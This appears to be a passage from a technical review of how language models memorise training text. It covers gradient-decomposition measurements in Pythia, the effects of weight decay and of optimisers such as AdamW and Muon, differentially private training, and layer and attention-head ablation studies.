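Memorised sequences also had higher self-alignment from the beginning of training, when the model could not have memorised anything. So at least part of the difference probably comes from the text itself, perhaps from how easy it is to learn. A high cosine also doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the effect depends on the other two factors too. Recited sequences had the highest sensitivity but the smallest updates.

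Recited sequences also aligned with one another, so training on one tended to lower the loss on others. Until about step 20,000, this came largely from attention in the lower layers. Some of what the model learns from a frequently copied passage may therefore be a shared ability to continue fixed text rather than a record of that passage.

### How other data erode a memory

The two kinds of memorised sequence differ most in how other training data affect them. Until step 128, the rest of the batch tended to lower the loss on recited sequences. From step 256 the alignment was negative and kept falling until the end of training, so the rest of the batch was pushing their loss back up. For recollected and control sequences, the alignment stayed close to zero after the earliest steps.

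Eichin and colleagues infer that recited passages need many copies because training constantly overwrites what the model has learned of them. They also infer that recollected sequences need only a few copies because the model stores them along directions in weight space that other updates barely disturb.

The measurements would also fit an account in which repetition comes first. If a model sees a passage regularly, its loss on that passage will settle at a level where the improvement from each copy balances the forgetting between copies. Almost any text that repetition keeps in memory would then show negative alignment with other data, whether or not the model needed that many copies to learn it. Selection matters too, because a rare sequence eroded by other updates would probably not be in the recollected group. A fairer test would insert the same passages with different numbers of copies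 and measure how much each erodes.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, training on other data weakens the memory of recited sequences mainly in layers 0–3. The loss on memorised sequences is also most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, where self-alignment is highest.

Among the types of layer, MLPs contribute most to the self-alignment of memorised sequences, about twice as much as they do for controls. Some of this contribution reflects their size, since MLPs make up roughly two-thirds of the weights in Pythia's layers, but size cannot explain the difference from controls. The input embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, contribute about as much as the MLPs for recollected sequences. Attention also contributes more for memorised sequences than for controls.

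These figures show where updates affect the loss on a passage, but not whether the same weights store the passage once it is memorised. Eichin's team tested that separately by zeroing the highest-scoring weights.

### The part played by weight decay

Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − αλ at each step, where α is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, so each earlier update's contribution shrinks by the same factor. Pythia uses a weight decay of 0.01. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003, chosen here for illustration, 100,000 steps would remove about 26% of an early update. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) uses this cumulative shrinkage to estimate how much the updates from each tenth of training contribute to the final weights. It finds that weight decay and the learning-rate schedule both affect forgetting.

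In the Pythia decomposition, weight decay raised the loss on recited sequences throughout training, again mainly through the lower layers. Its effect on recollected sequences shrank towards zero in the second half of training. In the largest models, weight decay slightly favoured the memorised sequences on average.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) provides some independent support for the general effect. It compares models trained with different amounts of weight decay. Models with more weight decay had a smaller gap between their loss on held-out text and on the training data. This gap is an average over all the training text, so it does not show which passages a model forgets.

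In the ExPLAIND paper, Eichin and colleagues trained a transformer to add numbers modulo 113, a small synthetic task that gives a clearer view of how weight decay affects memorised answers. The transformer fitted the training sums almost perfectly by about step 800 but failed on new ones until much later, reaching 100% accuracy on them at step 1,939. Weight decay became relatively more influential in the last phase of training, and they suggest that it suppresses memorised answers once the network has a general method. The result may not carry over to the text that matters most for privacy, because no general rule can produce a memorised phone number.

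### Predicting memorisation from gradients

If these measurements capture something about memorisation, they should improve on predictions from loss alone. Eichin and colleagues therefore also trained their linear classifier on five features from the decomposition, with and without the loss. The features were self-alignment, alignment with other training data, alignment with weight decay, sensitivity and update size. They tested each classifier on held-out sequences using six-fold cross-validation.

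| Model and checkpoint | Loss only | Loss and decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1B, step 10,000 | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 10,000 | 77.3% | 88.3% |

For the 1-billion-parameter model, every version of the classifier scored between 67% and 69% up to step 256. At step 10,000, the decomposition features alone reached 75.0%, which was worse than loss alone. The combined classifier peaked at 96.1% at step 40,000. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, loss alone did not match the combined classifier until the final checkpoint.

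With 128 sequences, the improvement at step 10,000 is 8 more correct answers for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one. The larger model's result is more convincing, and also more useful because loss alone is a poorer guide in larger models.

Self-alignment was the strongest positive predictor when the classifier had only the decomposition features. When the classifier also had the loss, self-alignment and update size added little, so most of the information in self-alignment was already in the loss. The features that did improve prediction were sensitivity, especially early in training, and alignment with other data and with weight decay. These features describe how exposed a sequence is to forgetting.

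Another reason for caution is that the control sequences came from the end of the training data, which most of the checkpoints had not reached. In later checkpoints, the classifier may partly be separating text the model has seen from text it has not, which is easier than separating memorised text from text the model saw but did not memorise.

### Simulated updates and missing momentum

Eichin and colleagues had to reconstruct Pythia's updates because they had no saved optimiser states for it. For the EuroLLM test in their ExPLAIND paper, they similarly simulated an update at each of 37 checkpoints of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The contributions added up to the simulated change in loss, with an average error of less than 0.01% of the typical change. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the simulated updates resemble those made in training.

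Adding a sequence to a simulated batch shows how that text would affect the model if it appeared at that point in training. Pruthi's team had already pointed out that TracIn's checkpoint formula can be read this way, even for text outside the training data. Eichin's team took the idea of injecting sequences from *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), which studied how a multilingual model stops copying words and starts translating them. That study used ExPLAIND to find weights that promoted copying, then tested them by scaling them. Doubling one group in layers 0–2 almost tripled copying in the final model, and halving it reduced the copying of source words while lowering translation accuracy by less than four percentage points. A second group, in layers 6–9, was expected to suppress copying, but both doubling and halving it made the model copy more from the examples in its prompt. The high-scoring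 weights therefore affected copying in both cases, but the scores were less reliable for predicting whether the weights promoted or suppressed it.

The most serious gap is momentum, which Eichin's team set to zero. Pythia trained with β = 0.9, so each batch late in training supplies only a tenth of the momentum average that AdamW uses at that step, and earlier batches supply the rest. About half of the direct effect of an example's gradient occurs within seven steps, and 90% takes more than 20. This fits the results of an experiment that swapped new batches into a training run at set points. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the loss on an inserted batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model saw it, then slowly rose. The researchers suspect that momentum caused the delay.

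Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, measured such delays by comparing pairs of training runs that differed in the gradient at a single step. In a small image network, ranking gradients by the immediate change in loss gave a correlation of only 0.545 with their ranking by largest effect over the next 12 steps. Following each gradient through AdamW's running averages raised the correlation to 0.888. For experiments on Pythia, they first trained each model for another 500 updates to build up a realistic optimiser state. Memorisation researchers could do the same at each checkpoint instead of leaving momentum out, though this would take some extra computation.

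Attribution over a whole run is even harder, because an early update changes the weights used to compute every later gradient. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked such estimates by removing an example from one update, repeating the rest of training and measuring the final loss. For GPT-2, the estimates' rank correlation with the retraining results was 0.37 to 0.48 using formulas that assumed SGD and 0.73 to 0.84 using formulas that modelled AdamW. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the better method's correlation was 0.28 at the highest learning rate tested and 0.67 at the lowest. Errors grew with the learning rate and, in tests on small image networks, with the amount of training remaining after the update.

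Eichin's method includes AdamW's rescaling but not its momentum, so it falls between the two kinds of formula. Leaving out momentum may matter less for group averages than for individual sequences, because momentum is an average of recent batch gradients and should push in broadly the same direction as a typical batch.

To rescale the updates, the team estimated the second moment from 256 held-out sequences and corrected for the noisier gradients of such a small sample compared with a full batch. They expect this to change the update by about 4% if the noise is roughly normal, and by less than 10% if it has heavier tails. The simulated updates lowered the loss on the memorised and control sequences, but many badly scaled updates would also do that. Self-alignment depends almost entirely on the rescaling, so it is worth checking against a model released with its real optimiser state. *OptiSelect*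 (2026) argues more broadly that every optimiser has its own geometry of influence, so self-alignment under AdamW need not resemble self-alignment under another optimiser.

The amount of computation required limits all of this work. Averaging over 100 points for each of 128 sequences at 33 checkpoints takes more than 400,000 gradient calculations per model. Eichin's team ran each decomposition on a single H200 GPU and left out the 12-billion-parameter Pythia because it required too much computation. They consider it infeasible to compute the features for the whole training set, and propose looking for less compute-intensive substitutes among the gradients that training computes anyway.

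### Logging every weight change in a small model

An earlier experiment recorded the updates as they happened, so they did not have to be reconstructed. Researchers trained small three-layer language models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using SGD without momentum. For every training example, they stored the change it made to each weight outside the embeddings, which took about 882 gigabytes. They had first tried recording whole batches, but could not discern a link between the weight changes and the text in a batch.

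At each step, the researchers kept the 1,000 largest changes, about 0.13% of the weights. For each weight, they then collected the examples responsible and looked for words that were unusually common in them. For instance, examples about sport had made large changes to one weight, and their unusually common words included "finals", "scoring" and "federer". The selected weights often belonged to the same neuron, so the researchers grouped them by neuron and tested each neuron by setting its weights to zero.

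One neuron in the last layer had changed sharply on examples containing "war". The researchers looked at the places where the model predicted "war" either with the neuron intact or with it removed. In 56% of them, removing the neuron changed the prediction, typically from some other word to "war". The neuron's activations had not revealed this link, so the log added information that was hard to get from the finished model.

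But removing the same neuron changed predictions of "film" and "brigade" about as often, though neither word had stood out in the log. Removing a neuron linked to sport changed only 14% of the relevant predictions of "season". Of the 46 neurons the method picked out, 23 had some connection to particular words, nearly all of them in the last layer. The method found nothing interpretable in the attention heads.

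Of the terms in the decomposition, the log recorded update size but not sensitivity or alignment. A large change to a weight shows that an example moved it, but not which predictions the change affected. This may be why the ablations found so many words that the log had missed. The experiment also covered common words rather than memorised passages. The method would be hard to scale, too. The researchers estimated that a complete log for a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would take about 490 exabytes, more than 500 million times the storage they had used.

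## Does the choice of optimiser change what is memorised?

The Pythia measurements describe memorisation under AdamW. A different optimiser would turn the same gradients into different weight changes, so the model might memorise different examples. This matters in practice now that Muon is a strong competitor to AdamW. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites recent Kimi and DeepSeek models as examples of Muon's use in frontier training.

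### How SGD, AdamW and Muon use a gradient

For a weight matrix W with gradient G, the basic rules are:

| Optimiser | What it subtracts from W at each step |
| --- | --- |
| SGD | α × G |
| AdamW | α × m ÷ √v + αλ × W |
| Sign descent | α × the sign of each entry of G |
| Muon | α × (a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ + …) |

As before, α is the learning rate, m and v are AdamW's two running averages, and λ sets the strength of weight decay. Sign descent is a simplified AdamW that theorists use because it is easier to analyse. Without averaging or weight decay, AdamW would divide each entry of the gradient by its own size, leaving only its sign, so every weight would move by the same amount.

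Muon works on the matrix as a whole. It keeps a running total of recent gradients and splits this total into patterns, s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …. The vectors a all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the vectors b. The strengths s are the total's singular values. Muon keeps the vectors a and b but sets every non-zero singular value to 1, as Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*. Computing the split exactly would be slow, so in practice Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications.

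A small example shows the difference. Suppose the gradient has the rows (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505). It is the sum of two patterns:

- a strong pattern with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), multiplied by 1
- a weak pattern with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), multiplied by 0.01

| Optimiser | Rows of the update, before the learning rate | Strong pattern | Weak pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
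| SGD | (0.505, 0.495), (0.495, 0.505) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

SGD keeps the 100 to 1 ratio between the two patterns. All four entries of the gradient are positive, so sign descent replaces each with 1 and loses the weak pattern completely. Muon gives both patterns equal weight.

Sign descent does better on some other gradients. If the gradient had the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.01), its singular values would again be 1 and 0.01, but taking signs would make them equal, as Muon does. The result depends on whether the two patterns share entries of the matrix. AdamW itself is less extreme than sign descent, because its running averages keep some information about how large and how consistent each gradient is.

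Equal weighting could help a model store rare items. Suppose the strong pattern links a common name to a birthday, and the weak pattern does the same for a name that occurs 100 times less often. In a simple memory, each link's strength in the gradient is proportional to how often the pair occurs. After one SGD step, the rare link has 1% of the weight of the common one, while after one Muon step they are equal. With SGD, the rare link eventually catches up because the gradient for the common pair shrinks once the model has learned it, but the rare pair takes longer to learn.

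The same property could lead a model to memorise noise. An accidental string of words in a single document also produces a weak pattern in the gradient, and Muon strengthens it just as it would a rare fact.

### Clean and shuffled text

Liu and colleagues compared the optimisers on a mixture of ordinary and shuffled text. They took 40 million tokens from web pages, cut them into blocks of 1,024 tokens and shuffled the tokens within each block with a probability of one half. A sentence like "the ship left port at dawn" might become "port dawn the at left ship". Shuffling keeps the frequency of each word but destroys the grammar, so a model can reliably continue a shuffled block only if it has memorised that block.

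They used each optimiser to train a model with 123 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. They then gave each model 128 tokens from the training text and checked whether its greedy continuation matched the original exactly.

| Optimiser | Clean, 1 token | Clean, 8 tokens | Shuffled, 1 token | Shuffled, 8 tokens | Final training loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muon | 88.9% | 44.8% | 65.0% | 12.2% | 1.143 |
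| AdamW | 90.1% | 49.8% | 55.8% | 7.0% | 1.440 |
| SGD | 93.4% | 60.3% | 32.9% | 1.3% | 2.310 |

All three models learned the clean text first. Muon's accuracy on the shuffled text began to rise much earlier than the others' and ended highest, but its accuracy on the clean text was the lowest. SGD showed the opposite pattern, and AdamW was between the two on every measure.

Liu's team conclude that models trained with Muon tend to memorise examples before they have fully learned the patterns in the data. They ran the experiment to explain a puzzling result in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. Before fine-tuning, a GPT-2 model trained with Muon had a lower loss on a set of maths problems than one trained with AdamW (3.200 against 3.510). After each model was fine-tuned with the same optimiser as before, the Muon model was slightly worse. If Muon leads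 a model to memorise the examples in a small fine-tuning set too readily, the model may learn less of the method they share.

The ranking of the optimisers is clear, but the experiment does not fully separate memorising from learning patterns, because the clean test passages also came from the training set. A model this small would rarely guess eight tokens in a row of unseen web text, so most of its exact matches on clean text are probably memorised too. If so, SGD led the model to memorise more of the ordinary prose and Muon more of the random strings. Testing the same models on held-out text would show which had learned more about the language in general.

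The final losses also differ widely. The SGD model had fitted much less of the shuffled half when training stopped, and it might have memorised more with further training. But unfinished training does not explain why it did better than the Muon model on the clean half. Training with SGD seems to have favoured the clean half more than training with Muon did, either because of the optimisers themselves or because of the learning rates that Liu's team selected for them.

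### Rare facts and the matrices that hold them

Eight months earlier, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, had described a similar tendency as a strength. They trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 synthetic people, such as when a person was born or where they worked. A few people appeared very often in the training data and most appeared rarely. The model soon answered questions about the most common people almost perfectly, whether it was trained with Muon, Adam or SGD. On rare people, it did poorly with SGD, better with Adam and best with Muon.

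No rule of language predicts a synthetic person's birthday, so a correct answer about a rare person is a memorised example. Recalling such a fact counts as better learning or as more memorisation depending largely on whether anyone wants the model to have the information. An optimiser that helps a model learn an obscure fact about chemistry could equally help it learn a phone number that appears once in the training data. The task doesn't test Liu's claim that memorisation gets in the way of learning patterns, because it contains few general patterns to learn.

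Wang's team also tested which parts of the transformer benefit from Muon. Each attention head has query and key matrices, which determine how much it draws from each position, and value and output matrices, which determine what information it carries over. The team trained models on web text with Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest, then measured the loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps.

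| Matrices trained with Muon | Held-out loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3.924 |
| Query and key | 3.893 |
| Value, output and MLP | 3.586 |
| All attention and MLP matrices | 3.565 |

Using Muon only for the value, output and MLP matrices gave 94% of the full improvement, while using it only for the query and key matrices gave 9%. Muon on the value and output matrices alone also helped much more than Muon on the query and key matrices, which are the same size, so the number of weights does not explain the difference. On the biography task, most of the gain on rare people also came from the value, output and MLP matrices.

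This fits earlier work that treats those matrices as the model's store of associations, but the evidence is indirect. It shows where changing the optimiser helps on average, and a fact about one person could still depend on the query and key matrices to bring the right name to the right position.

To explain the effect, Wang's team analysed a single matrix that maps each question to its answer. In one of their examples, 20% of the facts account for 80% of the training data, so each common fact appears 16 times as often as each rare one. They considered a single update just large enough to give the best-learned fact a high probability. With plain gradient descent, the probability of the worst-learned fact falls towards zero as the number of facts grows. With Muon, its probability is almost as high as that of the best-learned fact. Sign descent can match Muon or do badly, depending on whether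 the vectors for different facts share coordinates, as in the small matrices above.

The proof assumes that the vectors for different facts are exactly at right angles. Wang's team checked 3,000 facts in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and found average angles close to 90 degrees. But being nearly at right angles is a much weaker condition. In 1,000 dimensions, at most 1,000 vectors can be exactly at right angles to one another, whereas many more can be nearly so.

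### How many items can one update store?

*Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Every item is given random vectors, so a matrix can store many more items than it has dimensions, although the items then interfere with one another. Items are ranked from most to least common, and the frequency of the item with rank i is proportional to 1/i^c, where c is greater than 1. An item counts as stored if the correct answer gets the highest score.

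The table gives the number of items stored in d dimensions after one update on all the data. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so the last column illustrates growth rates and does not predict real counts.

| Optimiser | Items stored | With d = 1,000 and c = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | d^(1/(2c)) | 10 |
| Muon | d^(1 + 1/(2c)) | 10,000 |
| Maximum for any method | d² | 1,000,000 |

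The exponents come from comparing an item's own signal with the interference from other items. With SGD, the signal is the item's frequency, 1/i^c, and the interference from the most common items is about 1/√d. The signal is stronger when i^c < √d, or i < d^(1/(2c)). Muon amplifies the weak directions by a factor of about d^c, while the interference stays near 1/√d. The condition becomes (d/i)^c > 1/√d, and the limit on i rises to d^(1 + 1/(2c)).

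Muon's advantage depends on large batches, because an update cannot store an item that is not in its batch. In the same example, SGD stops benefiting from larger batches at about 32 items and Muon at about a million. Kim's team also simulated updates on 100,000 items and found that both optimisers were limited mainly by batch size up to roughly 100 items. Beyond that, SGD soon stopped improving, while Muon continued to improve.

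The advantage is also largest early in training. With c = 1.5, SGD takes three steps to store about d items, while Muon stores more than that in one. The theory predicts that both then approach the maximum at about the same rate. If real language models behaved like this, Muon's lead on shuffled text would be partly temporary, because SGD would memorise much of the same text later.

That prediction is uncertain. The multi-step analysis assumes that each item drops out of the gradient once the matrix has stored it. It also allows SGD's learning rate to rise steeply at every step, whereas language-model training normally lowers the rate over time. Kim and colleagues compare Muon with SGD and with Newton's method, a computationally demanding optimiser that uses curvature, but not with Adam. Their theory therefore doesn't explain the gap between Muon and AdamW in the experiment by Liu's team.

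### Onset of copying in diffusion models

Diffusion models provide some further evidence on whether an optimiser changes what a model memorises or only how soon. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training examples, then generates new samples starting from pure noise. Researchers say it has begun to memorise when it generates near-copies of its training examples.

In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained such a model on 2,048 strings from an artificial grammar. They used Adam and SGD, each with the largest learning rate that still converged reliably. The share of copies began to rise at nearly the same step with both. In a simpler network with one hidden layer, the two optimisers' timings differed by a constant factor, whatever the size of the training set.

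Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained a model to generate points from two clusters in eight dimensions, and it began to memorise after far fewer steps with Adam than with SGD. But they used a learning rate of 0.0006 for Adam and 0.006 for SGD, without setting each to its stable maximum. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a step with one optimiser is not equivalent to a step with another, and the number of steps before memorisation begins depends on how large the steps are.

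In the experiment by Bonnaire's team, models trained with Adam also produced good, original samples sooner. Adam seems to have sped up both generalisation and the memorisation that followed. With either optimiser, memorisation began later in proportion to the size of the training set. The language-model results look different, because models trained with Muon started memorising shuffled text earlier but finished with lower accuracy on clean text. Neither diffusion study tested Muon, and their optimiser comparisons used small synthetic datasets with many passes through the data, so they are weak evidence about language models.

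### Forgetting after a change of optimiser

The optimiser may also affect how much a model forgets during later training. Liu's team trained GPT-2 models on 8 billion tokens with AdamW or Muon and then fine-tuned each on instructions, maths or code. Models fine-tuned with their original optimiser forgot less for the same performance on the new task. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model pretrained with AdamW, fine-tuning on maths with AdamW again worked best.

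Their explanation is that each optimiser leaves a model with characteristic activations. AdamW produces sparser inputs to the weight matrices than Muon does, with more values close to zero. If fine-tuning changes a matrix by ΔW, they approximate the damage to the old task as

increase in the old loss ≈ ½ × average of |ΔW x|²

where x is an input that the matrix receives on old data. A change does little harm if it mostly affects directions that those inputs rarely use, and updates from the original optimiser tend to have a suitable form.

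The same reasoning might apply to memorised passages, but nobody appears to have tested this. Liu's team measured forgetting in GPT-2 as the average loss on held-out web text. That average could stay low even if the model forgot particular passages.

### Making a fair comparison

The learning rate can reverse a conclusion about optimisers. Earlier work found that LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, but it tested each method only at the learning rate that was best for learning the new task. When Liu's team tried several rates, they found, for every LoRA checkpoint, an ordinary one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. The learning rate also affects how fast weight decay erodes what the model memorised earlier.

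In the shuffled-text experiment, Liu's team tried four learning rates for each optimiser and kept the run with the best accuracy on clean text. This is reasonable, but it could favour runs that memorised little of the shuffled text. A different rule, such as choosing the lowest training loss, might have given different gaps. They also rescaled SGD's updates to a fixed size similar to Muon's, which makes the comparison fairer in one respect but means that their "SGD" is not the plain rule in the first table.

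The effect of batch size is harder to predict. Favero's team found that increasing the batch from 8 examples to the full training set of 128 did not change when a small network began to memorise. This is compatible with Kim's theory, which is about how many rare items each optimiser stores per update. The theory predicts that small batches hide the difference between optimisers. The batches in the shuffled-text experiment contained about 131,000 tokens, one-sixteenth as many as Pythia's, so Muon's lead might be larger at Pythia's batch size.

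The right point at which to compare the models is also unclear. Comparing them after the same number of steps favours the faster optimiser. Comparing them at equal training loss is also biased, because memorising the training text is one way to lower that loss. For a developer choosing an optimiser, equal held-out loss is probably the most useful basis, since it shows how much memorisation comes with a given level of general ability.

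The direct tests of memorised text and facts used small models, with 123 and 160 million parameters. The model in the shuffled-text experiment had about three parameters per training token, whereas Pythia-6.9B has roughly one parameter per 40 tokens. A model with that much capacity can store random strings, but the optimisers might differ less, or in other ways, when capacity is scarce. Researchers could test this with Hubble's method of inserting texts, tuning each optimiser separately and comparing what the models memorise at equal held-out loss.

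### Limiting the influence of one example

None of these optimisers guarantees a limit on how much one example can affect the finished model. Differentially private SGD does, by changing two things about each step. It first computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and shortens any that exceed a set length. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). It then adds random noise to the sum:

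new weights = old weights − learning rate × (sum of shortened gradients + noise) ÷ batch size

Because each example's contribution is small compared with the noise, the finished model would probably have been much the same without that example. The guarantee quantifies how similar the two models would be, which also limits how high the example can score on the counterfactual definition of memorisation. The guarantee is weaker for a passage with many copies, because each copy contributes its own gradient. A developer can feed the noisy gradient into AdamW without losing the guarantee.

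The main drawback is lower accuracy, because the noise hides useful information along with private details. Larger batches reduce the noise's effect but require more computation. Accuracy falls most on rare facts, because only a few examples support them and their combined signal may not stand out from the noise. Muon has the opposite effect on rare items, which suggests that a developer cannot easily have both strong privacy and good recall of obscure facts.

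Favero and colleagues mention a proposal to use differentially private SGD against copying in diffusion models, but they recommend stopping training early. They measured when copying began with training sets of up to 2,048 pictures and used those times to predict, to within 12%, when it would begin with 16,384. However, early stopping does not guarantee that any particular example won't be memorised, and it is less useful for language models, which can memorise repeated passages during a single pass through the data.

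## What does removing layers, attention heads or normalisation show?

Update accounting doesn't show whether the layers it identifies still hold a passage after training ends. Ablating parts of the finished model tests this more directly. It makes sense to start with large parts, because a model has few enough of them to test one at a time.

If a model can no longer recall a passage after part of the model is disabled, that part may have stored the passage. Or the part may only have passed information to where the passage is stored, or the model may no longer be able to write anything sensible. Researchers can check for general damage by testing the model on other text. It is much harder to tell whether a part stores a passage or only helps the model retrieve it.

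### Bypassing attention one layer at a time

In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) ran this test on attention in six fully trained models. Two were GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and four were Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion.

Menta's team overwrote the attention weights (the proportions in which each position draws on the text so far) in every head of one layer, so that each position drew only on itself. For example, if a head at the third word would have taken 70% of its input from the first word, 20% from the second and 10% from the third, it now took 100% from the third. The layer could no longer bring in anything from earlier in the text, but its MLP and normalisation still worked. Replacing the attention output with zeros would have been simpler but makes a model write gibberish.

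For each model family, they collected 15,000 training passages, more than 90% of which were extractable from models of every size. The GPT-Neo models were given 150 tokens of a passage and had to produce the next 50, while the Pythia models were given 32 and had to produce the next 32. They measured general ability with five benchmarks, including school science questions, questions about everyday physical tasks and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

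In GPT-Neo-1.3B, bypassing attention in many layers in the last quarter cut recall sharply and barely affected benchmark accuracy. Bypassing it in an early layer almost eliminated recall, but it also reduced benchmark accuracy to chance and made the text incoherent. The pattern was similar in the other models, although the larger Pythia models lost less of their recall. Bypassing a whole quarter of the layers at once cut exact recall almost to zero for every quarter, and bypassing the last quarter reduced benchmark accuracy least.

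Menta and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that bypassing attention in the deeper layers can stop recall without wrecking the model. This is narrower than their conclusion that memorisation comes mainly from attention in those layers. Recall depended on the early layers at least as much, and the deeper layers stand out only because the model's other abilities survived when their attention was bypassed.

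Exact recall is also easier to disrupt than multiple-choice accuracy, because it fails if a single token changes, whereas a multiple-choice answer stays correct as long as the right option still scores highest. Token accuracy fell too, but the team measured it on freely generated text, where early errors affect later tokens. The small change in perplexity on Wikipedia text is better evidence that general prediction was largely preserved. An even fairer test would compare the rise in loss on memorised passages with the rise on control passages under the same bypass.

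Menta's team also derived an upper limit on how far a bypass can move the output of a layer at the last position. Leaving out an approximation error, it is

change ≤ (1 + ‖W‖) × M × (1 − a)

Here a is the proportion that the position already drew from itself, M is the largest distance between its vector and any other position's, and ‖W‖ is the strength of the MLP, which is assumed to be linear. If a is 1, the bypass changes nothing. A second result shows that the next layer can amplify the change, which may be why early bypasses do more damage. But the formula gives only the largest possible change, and it has no term that distinguishes memorised text from other text.

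### Swapping layers in fine-tuned classifiers

Other evidence, including the update accounting for Pythia, points to the lower layers. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, reviewed the conflicting findings. Most studies of wrong labels in image classifiers had pointed to deeper layers, while early results on verbatim text pointed to lower ones. Studies of memorised facts had pointed to lower, middle or final layers. The studies differed in their data, models and methods, so it was unclear which difference explained the conflict.

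Dankers and Titov therefore applied the same methods to 12 text-classification tasks. They fine-tuned four language models with 12 layers each (BERT, OPT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) after changing 15% of the training labels to wrong ones. They also trained a twin of each model on the correct labels. Once the models had learned the wrong labels, they looked for the layers responsible in four ways:

- Layer swapping replaces some layers with the twin's.
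- Layer retraining resets some layers to their state before fine-tuning, then trains only those layers on the correctly labelled examples.
- The gradient method measures which layers would have to change most for the model to forget the wrong labels.
- Probing trains a classifier at each layer to tell mislabelled examples from the rest, and credits the layers where its score improves.

They first tested all four methods on models in which only two known layers could learn from the mislabelled data. Swapping and retraining almost always ranked one of those two layers highest. Probing and gradients did so just over 60% of the time, compared with one time in six for a random guess. This check favours swapping and retraining because, like the check itself, they treat each layer as a separate unit.

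In the main experiment, the wrong labels did not depend on any single layer. Changing the most important layer usually gave an error of less than 15%, on a scale where changing all 12 layers gives 100%. For the two tasks that Dankers and Titov describe in most detail, they had to change 7 to 10 neighbouring layers to undo the memorisation fully.

The lower layers mattered more on average. On every task, replacing the bottom six layers with the twin's stopped the model from giving the wrong labels, while replacing the top six did so on only a few tasks. In a larger OPT model with 24 layers, the middle layers mattered more than the late ones.

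The depth also varied with the task, and the order of tasks was largely the same in all four models. Early layers mattered most for tasks such as deciding whether one sentence implies another, and deeper layers mattered more for sorting texts by topic. The better a model handled new examples of a task, the deeper in the network it tended to move mislabelled examples towards their wrong class, with a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.94 within each model. Perhaps a model that has learned a good general rule first works out the true class and then overrides it, whereas a model without such a rule has less to override. If so, the pattern may not hold for memorised text.

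These results also gave researchers a reason to look inside the layers. If a model stored a wrong label in a few neurons in each of ten layers, swapping whole layers would make the memory look spread out. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* had already found that retraining single layers of image classifiers did little, and went on to search for individual neurons.

### Why different measures give different answers

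Suppose an early layer detects the opening of a passage, and a late layer uses that signal to raise the probability of the next word. Disabling either layer stops recall. Someone who reads the model's prediction after each layer will credit the late layer, because the right word only appears there. Someone who swaps layers may credit the early layer, because all later layers depend on its output.

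In the study by Dankers and Titov, probing suggested a larger role for deeper layers than swapping and retraining did, perhaps because a probe can detect information that the model does not use.

Chen and colleagues found signs of such a division of labour in their six model families. They converted the activations at each layer directly into next-token probabilities. The probability of the eventual output rose slowly through the early layers and jumped in the late ones. This happened for both memorised and unmemorised text, so the jump seems to be part of how models produce any output. The probability did reach a higher level for memorised tokens. They also added random noise at the first layer. Later layers removed some of its effect, but less when the text was memorised.

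Chen's team suggest that the early layers prepare a memorised continuation and the late layers turn it into output. If so, bypassing late attention could stop recall even if the passage is stored elsewhere. This is a hypothesis, because neither of their tests removed a memory from one stage while leaving the other intact.

### Removing a single head

A layer of Pythia-1B contains eight attention heads and an MLP, so a search by layer is coarse. Eichin and colleagues tested single heads in fully trained Pythia models, looking for the shared mechanism suggested by the alignment between recited sequences. The accounting gave scores only for whole attention layers, so they took the three highest-scoring layers and set the weights of each head to zero in turn.

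Most heads made little difference. But after the team zeroed head 0 in the first layer, Pythia-1B could complete only 6 of the 64 memorised sequences, 5 recited and 1 recollected. Loss on the control sequences rose by about 0.25, so the model typically gave each correct token about 22% less probability. This damage is noticeable but much less severe than the collapse Menta and colleagues saw when they bypassed early attention.

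If dozens of unrelated passages depend on one head, that head is more likely to do something they all need, such as passing on the preceding words, than to store their text. General damage to the model may also explain part of the drop, since exact recall is easily broken. To check, one could damage the model elsewhere until control loss rises by the same 0.25, then count how many passages the model can still complete.

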